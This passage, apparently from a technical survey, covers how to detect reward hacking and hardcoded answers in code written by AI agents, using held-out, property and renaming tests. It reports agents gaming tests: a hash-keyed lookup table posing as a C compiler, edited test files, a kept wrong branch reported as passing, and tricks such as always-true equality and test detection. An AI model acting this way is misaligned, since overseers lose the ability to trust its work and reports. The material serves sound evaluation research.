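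He and colleagues describe the candidates as independent attempts and acknowledge that the method fails when most of them share a misconception or the task is ambiguous. Hardcoding could cause a similar failure. One lookup table among 17 honest attempts at `merge` would stand out. But if most of the candidates were lookup tables that returned any input not in the table unchanged, they would agree on every input and win the vote.

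*BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) tries to avoid trusting the majority by treating both the programs and the tests as possibly wrong. It keeps a collection of model-written programs and another of model-written tests, and gives each item a probability of being correct. When two programs pass and fail exactly the same tests, BACE has a model write a script that generates inputs on which they might differ. If the programs do differ on an input, BACE records two new tests, one expecting each program's output. At least one of these tests must be wrong, and BACE relies on later results to show which.

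The more trustworthy a test is, the more its result changes the probabilities. The examples in the task description count as certainly correct. With the experiment's settings, and before a damping factor slows the changes, passing one of these examples multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 5, and failing one rules the program out. A newly generated test starts with a 20% chance of being valid, so passing it multiplies the odds by 1.17 and failing it multiplies them by 0.95. A doubtful test therefore can't easily eliminate a good program.

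The caution seems justified. On 80 recent programming problems, an earlier system that treated its generated tests as correct solved 52.1% with the model GPT-OSS-120b, fewer than the 57.5% the model solved without any tests. BACE solved 72.5%, and the best competing system solved 67.5%. Silva and Perera did not run a version of BACE without the comparisons between programs, so it is unclear how much those comparisons contributed.

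BACE relies on the examples in the task description, which would be a weakness against hardcoding. A lookup table of those examples would pass them all and gain the same early advantage as a correct program. Only the generated tests could then distinguish the two, and each starts with very little weight.

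## Held-out tests on agent-written programs

Held-out tests can be ordinary example tests that the agent never sees, so they don't require a general property or a second implementation. Two benchmarks from 2026 measured what such tests catch. One held back a random part of an existing test suite, and the other used new tests that combine features the visible tests check one at a time.

### A random sample of an existing suite

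In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models are now more than a year old. For each problem, the agent had ten minutes in a folder containing the problem statement, a solution template, a test script and a file of test cases. It could read and edit all of these files, and the script printed the expected output when a test failed. The researchers had removed a random 30% of the test cases, up to a maximum of ten, without telling the agents.

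Nine of the problems were ambiguous because their tests rejected some correct answers or required wrong ones. The counts below cover the other 145 problems and are calculated from the published percentages. A person reviewed every solution flagged by the held-out tests, a check for edited test files, or a model judge.

| Solution | Passed all tests | Passed visible tests only | Failed a visible test |
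|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Hardcoded | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 | 25 |

The table leaves out six runs in which Gemini CLI edited or deleted test files but still submitted a correct program.

None of the four hardcoded solutions passed all the tests. Two passed the visible tests, and the held-out tests caught both, though two is a very small number. The other two, both from Claude Code, failed visible tests because the agent had hardcoded only some of the answers, so someone who inspects only the programs that pass the visible tests would miss them. (The article's text says that all three of Claude Code's hardcoded solutions failed visible tests, but its table shows two.)

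Heuristic solutions did better, with six passing the visible tests and three of those, all by Claude Code, also passing the held-out tests. One of Claude Code's heuristics solved small inputs by brute force and returned 0 for all large ones. If the answer is 0 in nearly all the large test cases, a random sample of those cases won't reveal the flaw. Gabor and colleagues attribute the three passes to a poor distribution of test cases, which more held-out tests from the same suite would not have fixed.

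One suggestion is to have a strong model write a fuller test suite first. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) tried something similar on 41 recent problems from the contest site Codeforces. For any given number of test inputs, a Claude-based agent's tests caught more of the faulty programs in a test pool than tests from any of five other sources. The official sample tests, one of the five, caught none only because every program in the pool had already passed them.

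The held-out tests also flagged four honest solutions. Three used a correct method that was too slow for the six-second limit, and one missed an edge case. Almost half of the nine solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one were therefore honest. Failing a held-out test is strong evidence that something is wrong with a program but weak evidence that the agent cheated. The number of failures helps to distinguish cheating from honest mistakes, since each of the four honest solutions failed only one held-out test. Similarly, the honest but buggy version of `merge` would fail a few new tests, while the lookup table would fail most of them.

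### Special cases that held-out tests miss

Agents hardcoded much more often on the ambiguous problems, in nine of 27 runs. In one problem, the task was to give any pair of numbers that met a condition. Many pairs were correct for the input 1, but the test accepted only (20250126, 1), which an agent could hardly produce without copying it. Another problem's tests required "3 0" for the input 27, even though 0 was not an allowed value, and GPT-5 added logic to return that answer.

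Three of these nine hardcoded solutions also passed the held-out tests. This can happen when a program solves the problem properly and special-cases only the inputs with bad tests, so it gives correct outputs on the remaining tests.

Newer models also leave hardcoded branches in place. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes a scenario in which an agent takes over another model's half-finished program. One line returns 9 for the inputs 13 and 15 to satisfy a test that contains a typo, although the right answer is 0. A scripted colleague argues that the line is harmless because the real inputs will all be above a million. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised that 9 was wrong but kept the line and reported that all 43 checks passed, though its note did mention the line. GPT-6 Astra passed the same scenario. No number of held-out tests with inputs above a million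 would reach the line.

### Model judges compared with tests

Gabor and colleagues also asked seven language models to read each problem and the submitted code and classify the solution as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. The models made the following errors on the 308 solutions by Codex and Claude Code.

| Judge | Wrongly flagged, clear problems | Missed, clear problems | Wrongly flagged, ambiguous problems | Missed, ambiguous problems |
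|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Among the same two agents' solutions to the clear problems, the held-out tests caught two of the four hardcoded ones and wrongly flagged three honest ones. Gabor and colleagues conclude that judges are highly effective in clear cases and that held-out tests add little.

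The evidence for this is thin. The paper reports only 12 true cases of reward hacking, its term for getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Its other tables add up to 11, of which four are on clear problems. A judge that misses half of all hacks would still have about a 6% chance of catching all four. The reviewers also looked mainly at solutions that at least one method had flagged, so a hack that every method missed would probably count as honest.

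Contest solutions are short, so a block of stored answers stands out. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on larger projects. Deshpande and colleagues report a 63% detection rate for GPT-5.2 on synthetic coding sessions, which is consistent with that expectation.

Judges are much worse at finding ordinary mistakes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, review code that agents had written for real Python projects. Each model reviewed 1,090 wrong and 1,090 correct implementations of the same requests. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. On average, the models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

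The agents in that experiment never saw the tests used to identify wrong code, so they had no expected answers to copy. A judge can recognise a table of answers by its appearance, but it has to work out what the code does to notice a missing requirement. Held-out tests run the code, so they find either kind of fault whenever a test input triggers it.

A judge can also be less accurate than a small sample suggests. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes how researchers tuned a judge's prompt on 15 directories of code until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, agreement fell to 51.9%. In the same project, an automatic optimizer raised its scores by filling every explanation with keywords that the judge favoured. An agent that can see a judge's score could therefore raise it without improving the code, as it could with a visible test.

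Gabor and colleagues suggest running held-out tests first and sending only the failures to a judge, so that the judge reviews fewer solutions. In their data, the judge would have received every hardcoded solution to a clear problem, but not the three heuristics that passed all the tests.

### Tests that combine features

*SpecBench* has 30 tasks, ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task comes with a written specification, starter code full of stubs, and a reference implementation that passes every test. On average, a task has 59 visible tests, most of which check one feature, and 93 held-out tests, many of which combine several. The held-out tests are not sampled from the visible suite. The benchmark reports the gap between the two pass rates, so a program that passes all the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a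 gap of 40 percentage points.

In the task of writing a C compiler, Codex compiled the visible test programs with GCC, which was already on the machine, and recorded their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The table is indexed by a hash of each program's source text (a short number calculated from the text). Given a source file, this "compiler" computes the hash, looks up the stored output and produces machine instructions that print it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

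Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The run was managed by AIDE, a program that prompts the agent for many versions, continues from those with the highest visible test scores and keeps the top scorer. AIDE therefore selected the table over the compiler.

Automatically selecting the version with the highest visible score makes hardcoded code more likely to reach the user, even if the agent rarely writes it. Suppose an agent writes a lookup table in 2% of its versions, and the table always gets the highest visible score. A search over 50 independent versions would then select a lookup table about 64% of the time (1 − 0.98^50).

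A small change to the visible tests, such as adding a comment to each C program, would probably have exposed this table too. The comment changes the hash of the source text, so the lookup would fail, but it shouldn't change what a correctly compiled program prints.

### Code size and the number of visible tests

The gap tends to be larger on longer tasks. *SpecBench* reports that the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grows by 27 percentage points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in the reference implementation's size. Code size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), but the worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

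The gap could be larger on long tasks even if agents don't cheat more on them. The short tasks average 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, and the long ones average 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests, so the number of visible tests per thousand lines falls from about ten to about one. This leaves far more of a long program unchecked, so an agent that made honest mistakes at a constant rate would also have a larger gap on the long tasks.

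The researchers tried to narrow the gap by adding tests of combined features to the visible suite, first simpler ones and then some about as hard as the held-out tests. On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler task, it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. The database result is somewhat uncertain because that task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about nine points.

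Longer searches didn't reliably narrow the gap either. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and it rose in the later steps for Codex and Claude Code. The researchers think an agent can keep adding small fixes for particular tests without improving the design that the combined features need. More capable models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero.

### What the gap measures

*SpecBench* treats any positive gap as reward hacking. It argues that the held-out tests add no requirements beyond the specification, so an honest program that passes the visible tests should also pass the held-out ones. This would follow only if honest programs had no bugs. The honest but buggy version of `merge`, for example, would have a positive gap even though nobody tried to fit it to the tests.

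The researchers' inspection of the programs supports the weaker reading. They sorted the programs into genuine solutions, programs that missed edge cases, programs whose features didn't work together, and deliberate exploits. Exploits were rare, and the most common fault was features that didn't work together.

In one example, the agent built a SQL database with separate code for SELECT, JOIN, GROUP BY and HAVING, and the database passed every visible test. One held-out test joined an employees table to a departments table and grouped the result by a column from the join. The grouping code failed because it could not find columns that the joining code had added. The database passed only 35% of the held-out tests. *SpecBench* says that the agent was not deliberately cheating, but the 65-point gap still counts as reward hacking under its definition.

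A small gap can also be misleading. A program that does nothing fails both sets of tests and has a gap of zero, as happened in some of the compiler runs where the compiler didn't work at all. A tester should therefore look at the held-out pass rate first. The gap then shows how much the visible tests overstated that rate, but someone still has to read the code to find out why.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) makes the cause of a gap between public and held-out scores easier to identify by planting a shortcut in its machine-learning tasks. The shortcut works on the public data but not on the held-out data, so a gap suggests that the agent used it. The researchers use this gap to judge whether a reported gain was reward hacking. A software team could do something similar by including a recognisable but irrelevant pattern in the visible tests, such as expected outputs that all have even length.

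### Invalid inputs

*SpecBench* also tested the C compiler that Carlini built with parallel Claude agents. It passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out ones. Carlini didn't build it for this benchmark, so the 14.5-point gap can't come from fitting the visible tests.

Carlini's compiler failed 50 of the 299 held-out tests, mostly because it accepted invalid programs. A C compiler must reject a call that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters, a `break` outside a loop, or a variable defined twice in the same block, but this one accepted all three. Of the 299 tests, 61 checked for errors of this kind. Another 88 combined features in valid programs, and the compiler passed over 97% of them. The other 150 came from a suite that it had previously passed in full. These figures imply that it failed about 48 of the 61 error tests.

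Those 150 tests came from GCC's torture suite, a collection of more than 900 difficult C programs that the agents had used during development, so the tests weren't really held out for this compiler. If the compiler still passed all 150, its pass rate on the remaining tests was about 66%, compared with 83.3% overall.

The torture suite checks that correct programs produce correct output, and more tests of that kind would not have revealed the problem. The earlier tests of `merge` have the same weakness because their generator produces only valid intervals. If the specification also required `merge` to raise a `ValueError` for an interval that doesn't end after it starts, the tester would need a separate test:

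```python
bad = st.integers(0, 10).flatmap(
    lambda a: st.tuples(st.just(a), st.integers(0, a)))

@given(st.lists(interval()), bad)
def test_rejects_invalid(xs, x):
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        merge(xs + [x])
```

`bad` generates an invalid interval, whose end is no greater than its start, and the test adds it to a list of valid ones. The honest version of `merge`, with or without its bug, would fail this test immediately unless its author had written the check for invalid intervals.

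### Revising code until it passes

In both benchmarks, the agents could run the visible tests and revise their code. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* studies this step separately, using repairs to real Python projects. Its visible tests were machine-written from bug reports, and its hidden tests came from the projects' developers.

When a patch failed the machine-written tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could revise the code, the test or both up to 15 times. Only 22 of the 220 patches that had failed ended up passing, and 14 of those (64%) failed the hidden tests, compared with about 22% of the patches that had passed at the first attempt. With GPT-4o, 13 of 22 such patches failed the hidden tests. Including the patches that passed after revision raised Claude's overall failure rate on the hidden tests from 21.8% to 25.5%.

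The rise from 22% to 64% overstates the harm done by revision. The model had already failed on these problems once, so they were probably harder than average. Some of the machine-written tests may also have been wrong, in which case passing them would require a worse patch. The study doesn't separate faulty tests from faulty patches. Revision did fix some bugs. Seven patches that had failed the hidden tests passed them afterward, while two that had passed now failed, which raised the total passing from three to eight.

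A repair to the web framework Django shows how revised code can fit a test too closely. According to the bug report, stored JSON data appeared in Python's notation instead of JSON's. The machine-written test checked one small example, which the revised patch converted correctly. But for data that can't be written as JSON, the patch displayed a placeholder for an empty value. The developers' test required the original data to remain visible. The patch failed because the model missed this requirement, not because it used a table or special case.

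The problem persisted when the model couldn't see the machine-written test and was told only whether its code had passed. Under the most restrictive setting, eight of 14 revised Claude patches still failed the held-out tests. Knowing that the machine-written test had failed was enough for the model to keep changing the code until it passed.

Feedback from held-out tests can still be useful. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents 20 requests in a row on the same project and, after each failure, told them only that verification had failed. With this message and one chance to repair, agents fixed 28% to 60% of the newly failing tests, compared with 8% to 30% at the next request when they got no message. Telling agents once which test had failed worked about as well as repeating the bare message for three rounds. However, the share of projects in which a later request or a repair broke previously working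 behaviour was 3 to 9 percentage points higher.

Each time a tester reports a test's result to the agent, that test becomes a little less independent as a final check. A team that wants to give the agent feedback should therefore keep a second set of tests whose results it never shares with the agent.

### Keeping the agent away from the tests

Gabor and colleagues wrote the held-out cases to a different file from the visible ones, so a program that read its answers from the visible file would fail. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) go further in *Zero2Repo*, copying the agent's finished project into a fresh container without network access before adding the tests. Before using a test suite, they also check that it rejects programs with deliberate defects or forbidden shortcuts, a check similar to the test of the fake `merge` functions.

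A program can pass held-out tests with wrong output if it interferes with the comparison. The checklist that Yao and colleagues give their auditing agent lists code that makes wrong values compare as equal as something to look for. In Python, `merge` could return an instance of a list subclass whose equality method always returns `True`. The assertion `merge([(1, 4), (2, 6)]) == [(1, 6)]` would then pass, and so would every held-out test of the same form. The earlier comparison with `slow_merge` would catch this because it first copies the output into an ordinary list. LiveCodeBench-style tests avoid the problem by comparing printed text.

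The same checklist includes code that detects when it is running under a test, for example by looking for a variable that pytest sets. Held-out tests that use pytest would trigger the same behaviour, so it is worth running a few of them as ordinary scripts.

### Results on models from late 2026

Neither *EvilGenie* nor *SpecBench* covers the newest models, though Gabor and colleagues added later ones, up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a simpler setup with no held-out tests and GPT-5 as the only judge. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate of reward hacking fell with each generation, but the researchers can't rule out that the hacking has merely moved to harder tasks.

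*Zero2Repo* tests current models on 17 projects that the agent must build from a written specification. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, passed every hidden test on 15 of the 17. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the finished project failed at least one hidden test in 121 runs. In 95 of those runs, it still passed at least 90% of the tests, compared with 0% for the lookup-table compiler. But the agents had no visible tests to copy answers from, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models would hardcode answers.

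Catching a strong model's failures can now take hundreds of held-out tests. One of the two projects that GPT-6 Astra failed passed 505 of 507 held-out tests. If the tester had run only ten of them at random, the project would have passed all ten about 96% of the time. The other project passed 308 of 320, and would have passed ten random tests about 68% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching the first project's failure, the tester would have to run 394 of the 507 tests.

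## Property checks on programs that already pass their tests

Some programs that pass every example test, including the held-out ones, still fail a property test. Researchers have found this on benchmark problems, mostly using properties that language models wrote.

### Failures among passing programs

In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues call their version of the method X-PBT. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote programs for HumanEval and MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems. The researchers then ran model-written property tests on the programs that had passed the unit tests, and between 2.8% and 15.3% of those programs failed. On MBPP+, between 3.6% and 7.4% of the programs that had also passed a private test suite still failed a property.

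A model that misreads a task may put the same mistake into both its program and its property, and the program will then pass. Holloway and colleagues checked for this kind of bias with a round-robin in which different models took turns writing the properties. They concluded that bias towards a model's own code did not explain the failure rates. However, swapping models doesn't help when they all misread the task in the same way.

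The researchers also audited failures by hand and found that 26% of them exposed bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions. If a benchmark gets its expected outputs by running the reference, a program with the same bug will also pass the private tests. A property check might catch the bug, but more tests generated from that reference would not.

Some of HumanEval's solutions contain mistakes. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) ran all 164 solutions on an extended suite with about 80 times as many tests, and 21 failed. They excluded five whose task descriptions were ambiguous and had Claude Sonnet 4 write property tests and example tests for the other 16.

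| Tests that caught the bug | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Both kinds | 9 |
| Property tests only | 2 |
| Example tests only | 2 |
| Neither | 3 |

Property tests and example tests each caught 11 of the 16 programs, and together they caught 13. The model typically wrote three to five properties for a problem, compared with 10 to 20 example tests. Sixteen programs are too few to show which kind is better, but the results are a good reason to use both.

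### False alarms

A program can also fail a property check because the property is wrong. The published summary of X-PBT gives no false-alarm rate, so its figures count property failures rather than confirmed bugs. This matters most for the low figures. If 2% of correct programs failed because of a mistaken property, more than half of a 3.6% failure rate would be false alarms. Tanaka and colleagues removed defective tests before counting, so their experiment doesn't provide a false-alarm rate either.

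Running each property on a trusted solution first would remove many false alarms, but a failure there can also come from the software that runs the tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a study in which models write tests for services that agents have built, counted 323 of the tests as invalid. The researchers later found that their software had called every test function without arguments, which made 282 of the 323 tests fail on every program, including the reference implementation.

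### Renaming the objects in a logic task

The studies above test for wrong programs of any kind. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses a metamorphic check called *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing* to detect stored answers specifically.

The tasks describe some trains and their cars, with labels for which trains go east. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the directions. For example, suppose `train0` has a red car and goes east, while `train1` has a blue car and goes west. A good rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car. The model can also write `eastbound(train0)`, which, like a lookup table, gives the right answer for both trains without explaining why `train0` goes east.

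The researchers tell the two apart by keeping the model's rule and renaming the objects in the task. `train0` becomes `t1`, its car becomes `c1`, and the colours stay the same. The rule about red cars still works, but the rule that names `train0` no longer matches any train. They count an answer as a shortcut if it is right on the original task and wrong on the renamed one.

Some shortcuts were less obvious than a list of trains. In one answer, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a general rule, that a train goes east if it has any one of several cars, but the cars it listed were specific ones from the task.

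The benchmark has 250 tasks at each of four difficulty levels. Six of the 16 model configurations are listed below, with the number of shortcuts at each level and the share of hard tasks the model solved with a rule that still held after renaming.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
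| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |

The other ten configurations produced no shortcuts. Without the renaming check, GPT-5 nano would have seemed to solve about 77% of the hard tasks and ranked far above GPT-5. About 96% of those apparent solutions were shortcuts.

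Helff and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts when it had more time to reason, but it also solved far more tasks properly. The extra reasoning seems to have helped it do both.

The researchers attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards the ones that pass. None of the models trained without it took shortcuts, but neither did two OLMo-3 models trained with it. GPT-5 nano alone took 368 of the 500 shortcuts in the table. The researchers also had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

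Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a small OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps each, rewarding one for answers that were correct on the original task and the other for answers that were correct after renaming. They tracked both scores throughout, each out of 10.

In the first copy, the two scores rose together until around step 250. After that, the score on the original tasks kept rising while the score on the renamed tasks levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points. In the second copy, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment used one run per reward on a seven-billion-parameter model, so larger models might behave differently. Still, the runs differed only in the reward, which gave no credit for shortcuts in the second run.

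Renaming can expose only rules that depend on names. A model could instead describe each eastbound train by its full set of colours and lengths and join the descriptions with "or". That rule would be just as useless on a new train, but it would pass the renaming check because renaming doesn't change colours or lengths.

### The same check on ordinary software

Helff and colleagues' tasks all involve logical rules about trains, so we are inferring that the method would work on ordinary software. The mechanism does carry over to `merge`, whose intervals can be shifted along the number line just as trains can be renamed. Adding 100 to every endpoint of the input should add 100 to every endpoint of the output.

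```python
def shift(xs, k):
    return [(a + k, b + k) for a, b in xs]

for xs in [[(1, 4), (2, 6)], [(6, 9), (1, 3), (2, 5)]]:
    assert merge(shift(xs, 100)) == shift(merge(xs), 100)
```

The two lists come from the visible tests. The lookup table has an answer for [(1, 4), (2, 6)] but returns the shifted list, [(101, 104), (102, 106)], unmerged, so it fails. It would pass on most random lists, because it returns both the original and the shifted list unchanged. The check therefore has to start from inputs the agent has seen.

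The honest but buggy version passes this check, as do the stubs and the span version, because moving the intervals doesn't affect what these programs do. The check is therefore a poor test of correctness, but it is useful for diagnosing a program that has already failed another property. If that program also fails when the intervals in a visible test input are moved, it probably treats that input specially. An agent that knew about the check could get around it by storing each interval's distance from the smallest start.

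For other software, the tester has to know which changes to the input are harmless. Renaming a customer shouldn't change an invoice total, but changing the country might. When there is no harmless change, the tester can change the input and work out the new correct output. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long software projects, does this with public test suites, whose expected outputs an agent could hardcode. It includes tests for the Ethereum blockchain with altered account balances and computation limits, so the agent has never seen the correct outputs.

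### Property tests in existing Python projects

*An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) is the largest comparison of property tests with unit tests, and it uses code in which nobody was trying to fool the tests. Ravi and Coblenz studied 426 Python programs that use Hypothesis and sorted their property tests into 12 categories. They then generated mutants of 40 projects and recorded which tests caught them. On average, a property test caught about 50 times as many mutants as a unit test.

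The comparison is per test, and each property test runs the code on many inputs. The figure also doesn't show how many mutants only the property tests caught. In Canedo's simulator, there were just three such mutants.

*Teralizer* (2025) found a similarly small gain from a tool that automatically turns Java unit tests into property tests. On mature tests from the Apache Commons utilities, the tool raised the share of mutants caught by only 0.05 to 0.07 percentage points, compared with 1 to 4 points on machine-generated tests. It wouldn't suit code from an agent that may have hardcoded the answers, because it derives each property from what the program does, and a property derived from a lookup table would only describe the table.

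Mutants also differ from hardcoded programs in ways that affect which tests catch them. Ravi and Coblenz found that tests for exceptions, for membership of a collection and for types were over 19 times as effective at catching mutants as other property tests. That makes sense, since a small change to working code can easily make it crash or return the wrong kind of value. But the empty stub of `merge` would pass checks for both.

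Of the mutants that the property tests caught, 76% failed within the first 20 inputs. This suggests that most of those mutants misbehave on a fairly large share of inputs, as the lookup table does. It is weak evidence of how property tests would perform on a program that is correct except for one hardcoded branch.

### Properties as feedback during code generation

Properties can also help a model repair its code. *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation* (He, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes Property-Generated Solver, in which one agent writes a program and another tests it. The testing agent writes up to five properties and a script that generates 20 inputs. Before using a property, it checks that the property accepts the correct outputs in the public tests and, ideally, rejects known wrong outputs from earlier attempts. If the program breaks a property,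 the system returns the shortest failing input, the program's output and a description of the property. The first agent then revises the program, up to five times.

The system's worked example is prime factorization. A model might write an example test that expects [2, 3] for 12, when the right answer is [2, 2, 3]. Checking that the factors multiply to 12 and are in order avoids this mistake. But a stub that returns [12] passes both checks, because neither requires the factors to be prime. He, Shao and colleagues call these properties partial. The public tests would still reject the stub if they included 12.

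They tested the system on HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench with three models from 2024 and early 2025. The share of tasks solved on LiveCodeBench changed as follows.

| Model | No feedback | Best competing method | With properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 26.7% | 31.3% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 31.8% | 34.7% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-32B | 64.4% | 72.5% | 74.5% |

The gains over the best competing method are small, at 1.3 to 2 percentage points. He, Shao and colleagues report relative gains of 23.1% to 37.3%, but only on problems that the model failed at first. On all of HumanEval, for instance, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 89.0% of the tasks using properties and 86.6% using the best competing method.

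Properties helped more where visible tests had stopped being useful. The researchers looked at LiveCodeBench problems that the model failed without feedback but could solve with feedback from every hidden test. Feedback from the public tests alone repaired 46.6% of these programs. Adding properties raised this to 75.9%, repairing just over half of the rest.

Public tests were especially weak on the hard problems. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's first attempts passed the public tests on 18.1% of these problems but the hidden tests on only 1.1%, so about 94% of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong.

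The experiment also gives some evidence for Keefer's claim that models benefit from small failing inputs. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-32B solved 74.5% of the LiveCodeBench tasks when given the shortest failing input, compared with 71.5% when given the longest. The system only selected from inputs it had already generated, so Hypothesis's shrinking could plausibly help more.

The properties weren't fully independent of the code, however. The prompt for writing the checks included both the problem and the candidate program, so the testing agent could repeat the program's mistakes. The checks were also often wrong. They were accurate on 82.4% of the easy problems, 62.8% of the medium ones and 48.9% of the hard ones. This was much better than the model's first attempts at writing the code, but a team that rejected programs for failing such checks could expect false alarms.

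An agent that receives feedback from properties can fit its code to them, as it can with any visible test. He, Shao and colleagues scored the final programs with hidden tests, so the overall gains are real. They didn't examine whether any program had special-cased the inputs that broke a property.

### The missing measurement

No published experiment appears to have run property tests on agent-written solutions that people had already identified as hardcoded. The share of such solutions that property tests would catch is therefore unknown.

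That figure can't be calculated from the existing results. X-PBT and Property-Generated Solver count wrong programs of every kind, most of which may contain honest mistakes. *PBT-Bench* (2026) measures how well agents write property tests, using bugs that its developers chose for the purpose rather than hardcoded solutions. Helff and colleagues count stored answers, but they define a shortcut as an answer that fails the renaming check. The check therefore catches every shortcut by definition, and their results can't show how many other stored answers it missed.

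The closest experiment is in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), though the paper doesn't describe its tests as property tests. The researchers asked a model to write new tests that would reject patches known to exploit weak tests in training tasks for coding models. A model judge approved 92 of the new tests, and 61 of those produced a clear result when run.

| Result of running the new test | Tests |
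|---|---|
| Rejected the exploit and accepted the correct patch | 31 |
| Accepted both | 16 |
| Rejected the correct patch | 14 |

Only about half of these tests worked as intended. In another run, the researchers checked 105 of the generated tests against the correct patch, and 65 (61.9%) rejected it. The mistakes included a wrong import path and an assertion that required the opposite of the documented behaviour. Any measurement of property tests would need the same check on correct programs, because a property that rejects every program also rejects all the hardcoded ones.

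A first attempt could reuse the solutions that Gabor and colleagues reviewed by hand, which include 13 hardcoded solutions and hundreds of genuine ones. Even if the properties caught all 13, the true catch rate could be as low as 79% at 95% confidence. Nine of the 13 also come from problems with faulty tests, where a hardcoded answer is sometimes valid. For example, a sound property should accept the pair (20250126, 1) even if the program copied it from the test.

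## What good properties demand of developers

The property test for `merge` is about a dozen lines, and its generator only has to put two numbers in order. Most code takes more work to test this way. A developer has to find a statement that is always true, settle what the requirements leave open, generate inputs that reach the difficult cases, and decide what each failure means.

The best account of this work is *Property-Based Testing in Practice* (2024), for which Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues held 30 interviews at Jane Street, the trading firm behind Pierce's list of common properties. Twenty-six interviews were with developers who used property tests in their daily work, and four were with developers who maintained the testing tools. Those who gave their background had a median of six years' experience with the method. The researchers looked for critics but found only two, so the difficulties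 they report are mostly those of experienced developers who like property testing. The researchers also develop such tools.

The developers found property tests most worthwhile for critical or widely used code, such as a library used in 50,000 places or code for messages to a stock exchange. In ten interviews, they said the tests had found bugs that other methods missed. In 18 interviews, they mentioned code review, where a reviewer can read one short property instead of thousands of lines of example tests. This should help even more when an agent writes code faster than anyone can read it.

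### Finding a property

Sixteen of the 30 developers said that writing specifications slowed their work down. One said the most common failure was not knowing which properties to test. Most got around this by writing a property test after they noticed an obvious property, rather than choosing the method first and then searching for a property. The most popular kind of property was comparison with a reference or a simple model (17 of 30), followed by round trips and textbook properties (11 each).

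Finding properties may be harder outside Jane Street. Before the main study, Goldstein and colleagues interviewed seven industrial users of Hypothesis in a pilot, which Pierce (2022) presented in *Understanding Property-Based Testing by Talking to People*. The team says these Python developers had more trouble coming up with specifications than the developers at Jane Street.

Open-source Python projects show a similar preference for comparisons. In *Property-based testing in Python* (2026), de Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues classified a random sample of 367 Hypothesis tests. About 30% compared the code with something trusted, and 14% checked a round trip. The median test had 14 lines, so typing is rarely most of the work.

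Hypothesis includes a tool called Ghostwriter that writes tests from templates. Of the 203 tests of the kinds it supports, De Oliveira and colleagues judged that it could have produced 37 in full and another 61 in part. Ghostwriter's template for comparing two sorting functions leaves the generator blank, so the developer still has to supply the inputs.

Developers sometimes have to change code before they can write a property for it. At Jane Street, properties were harder to find for code with hidden state, such as a variable that changes between calls. One developer there thought it was worth reorganizing code to make it testable this way. A web shop's developers, for example, could move the price calculation out of the function that also saves the order and charges the card.

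### Settling the requirements

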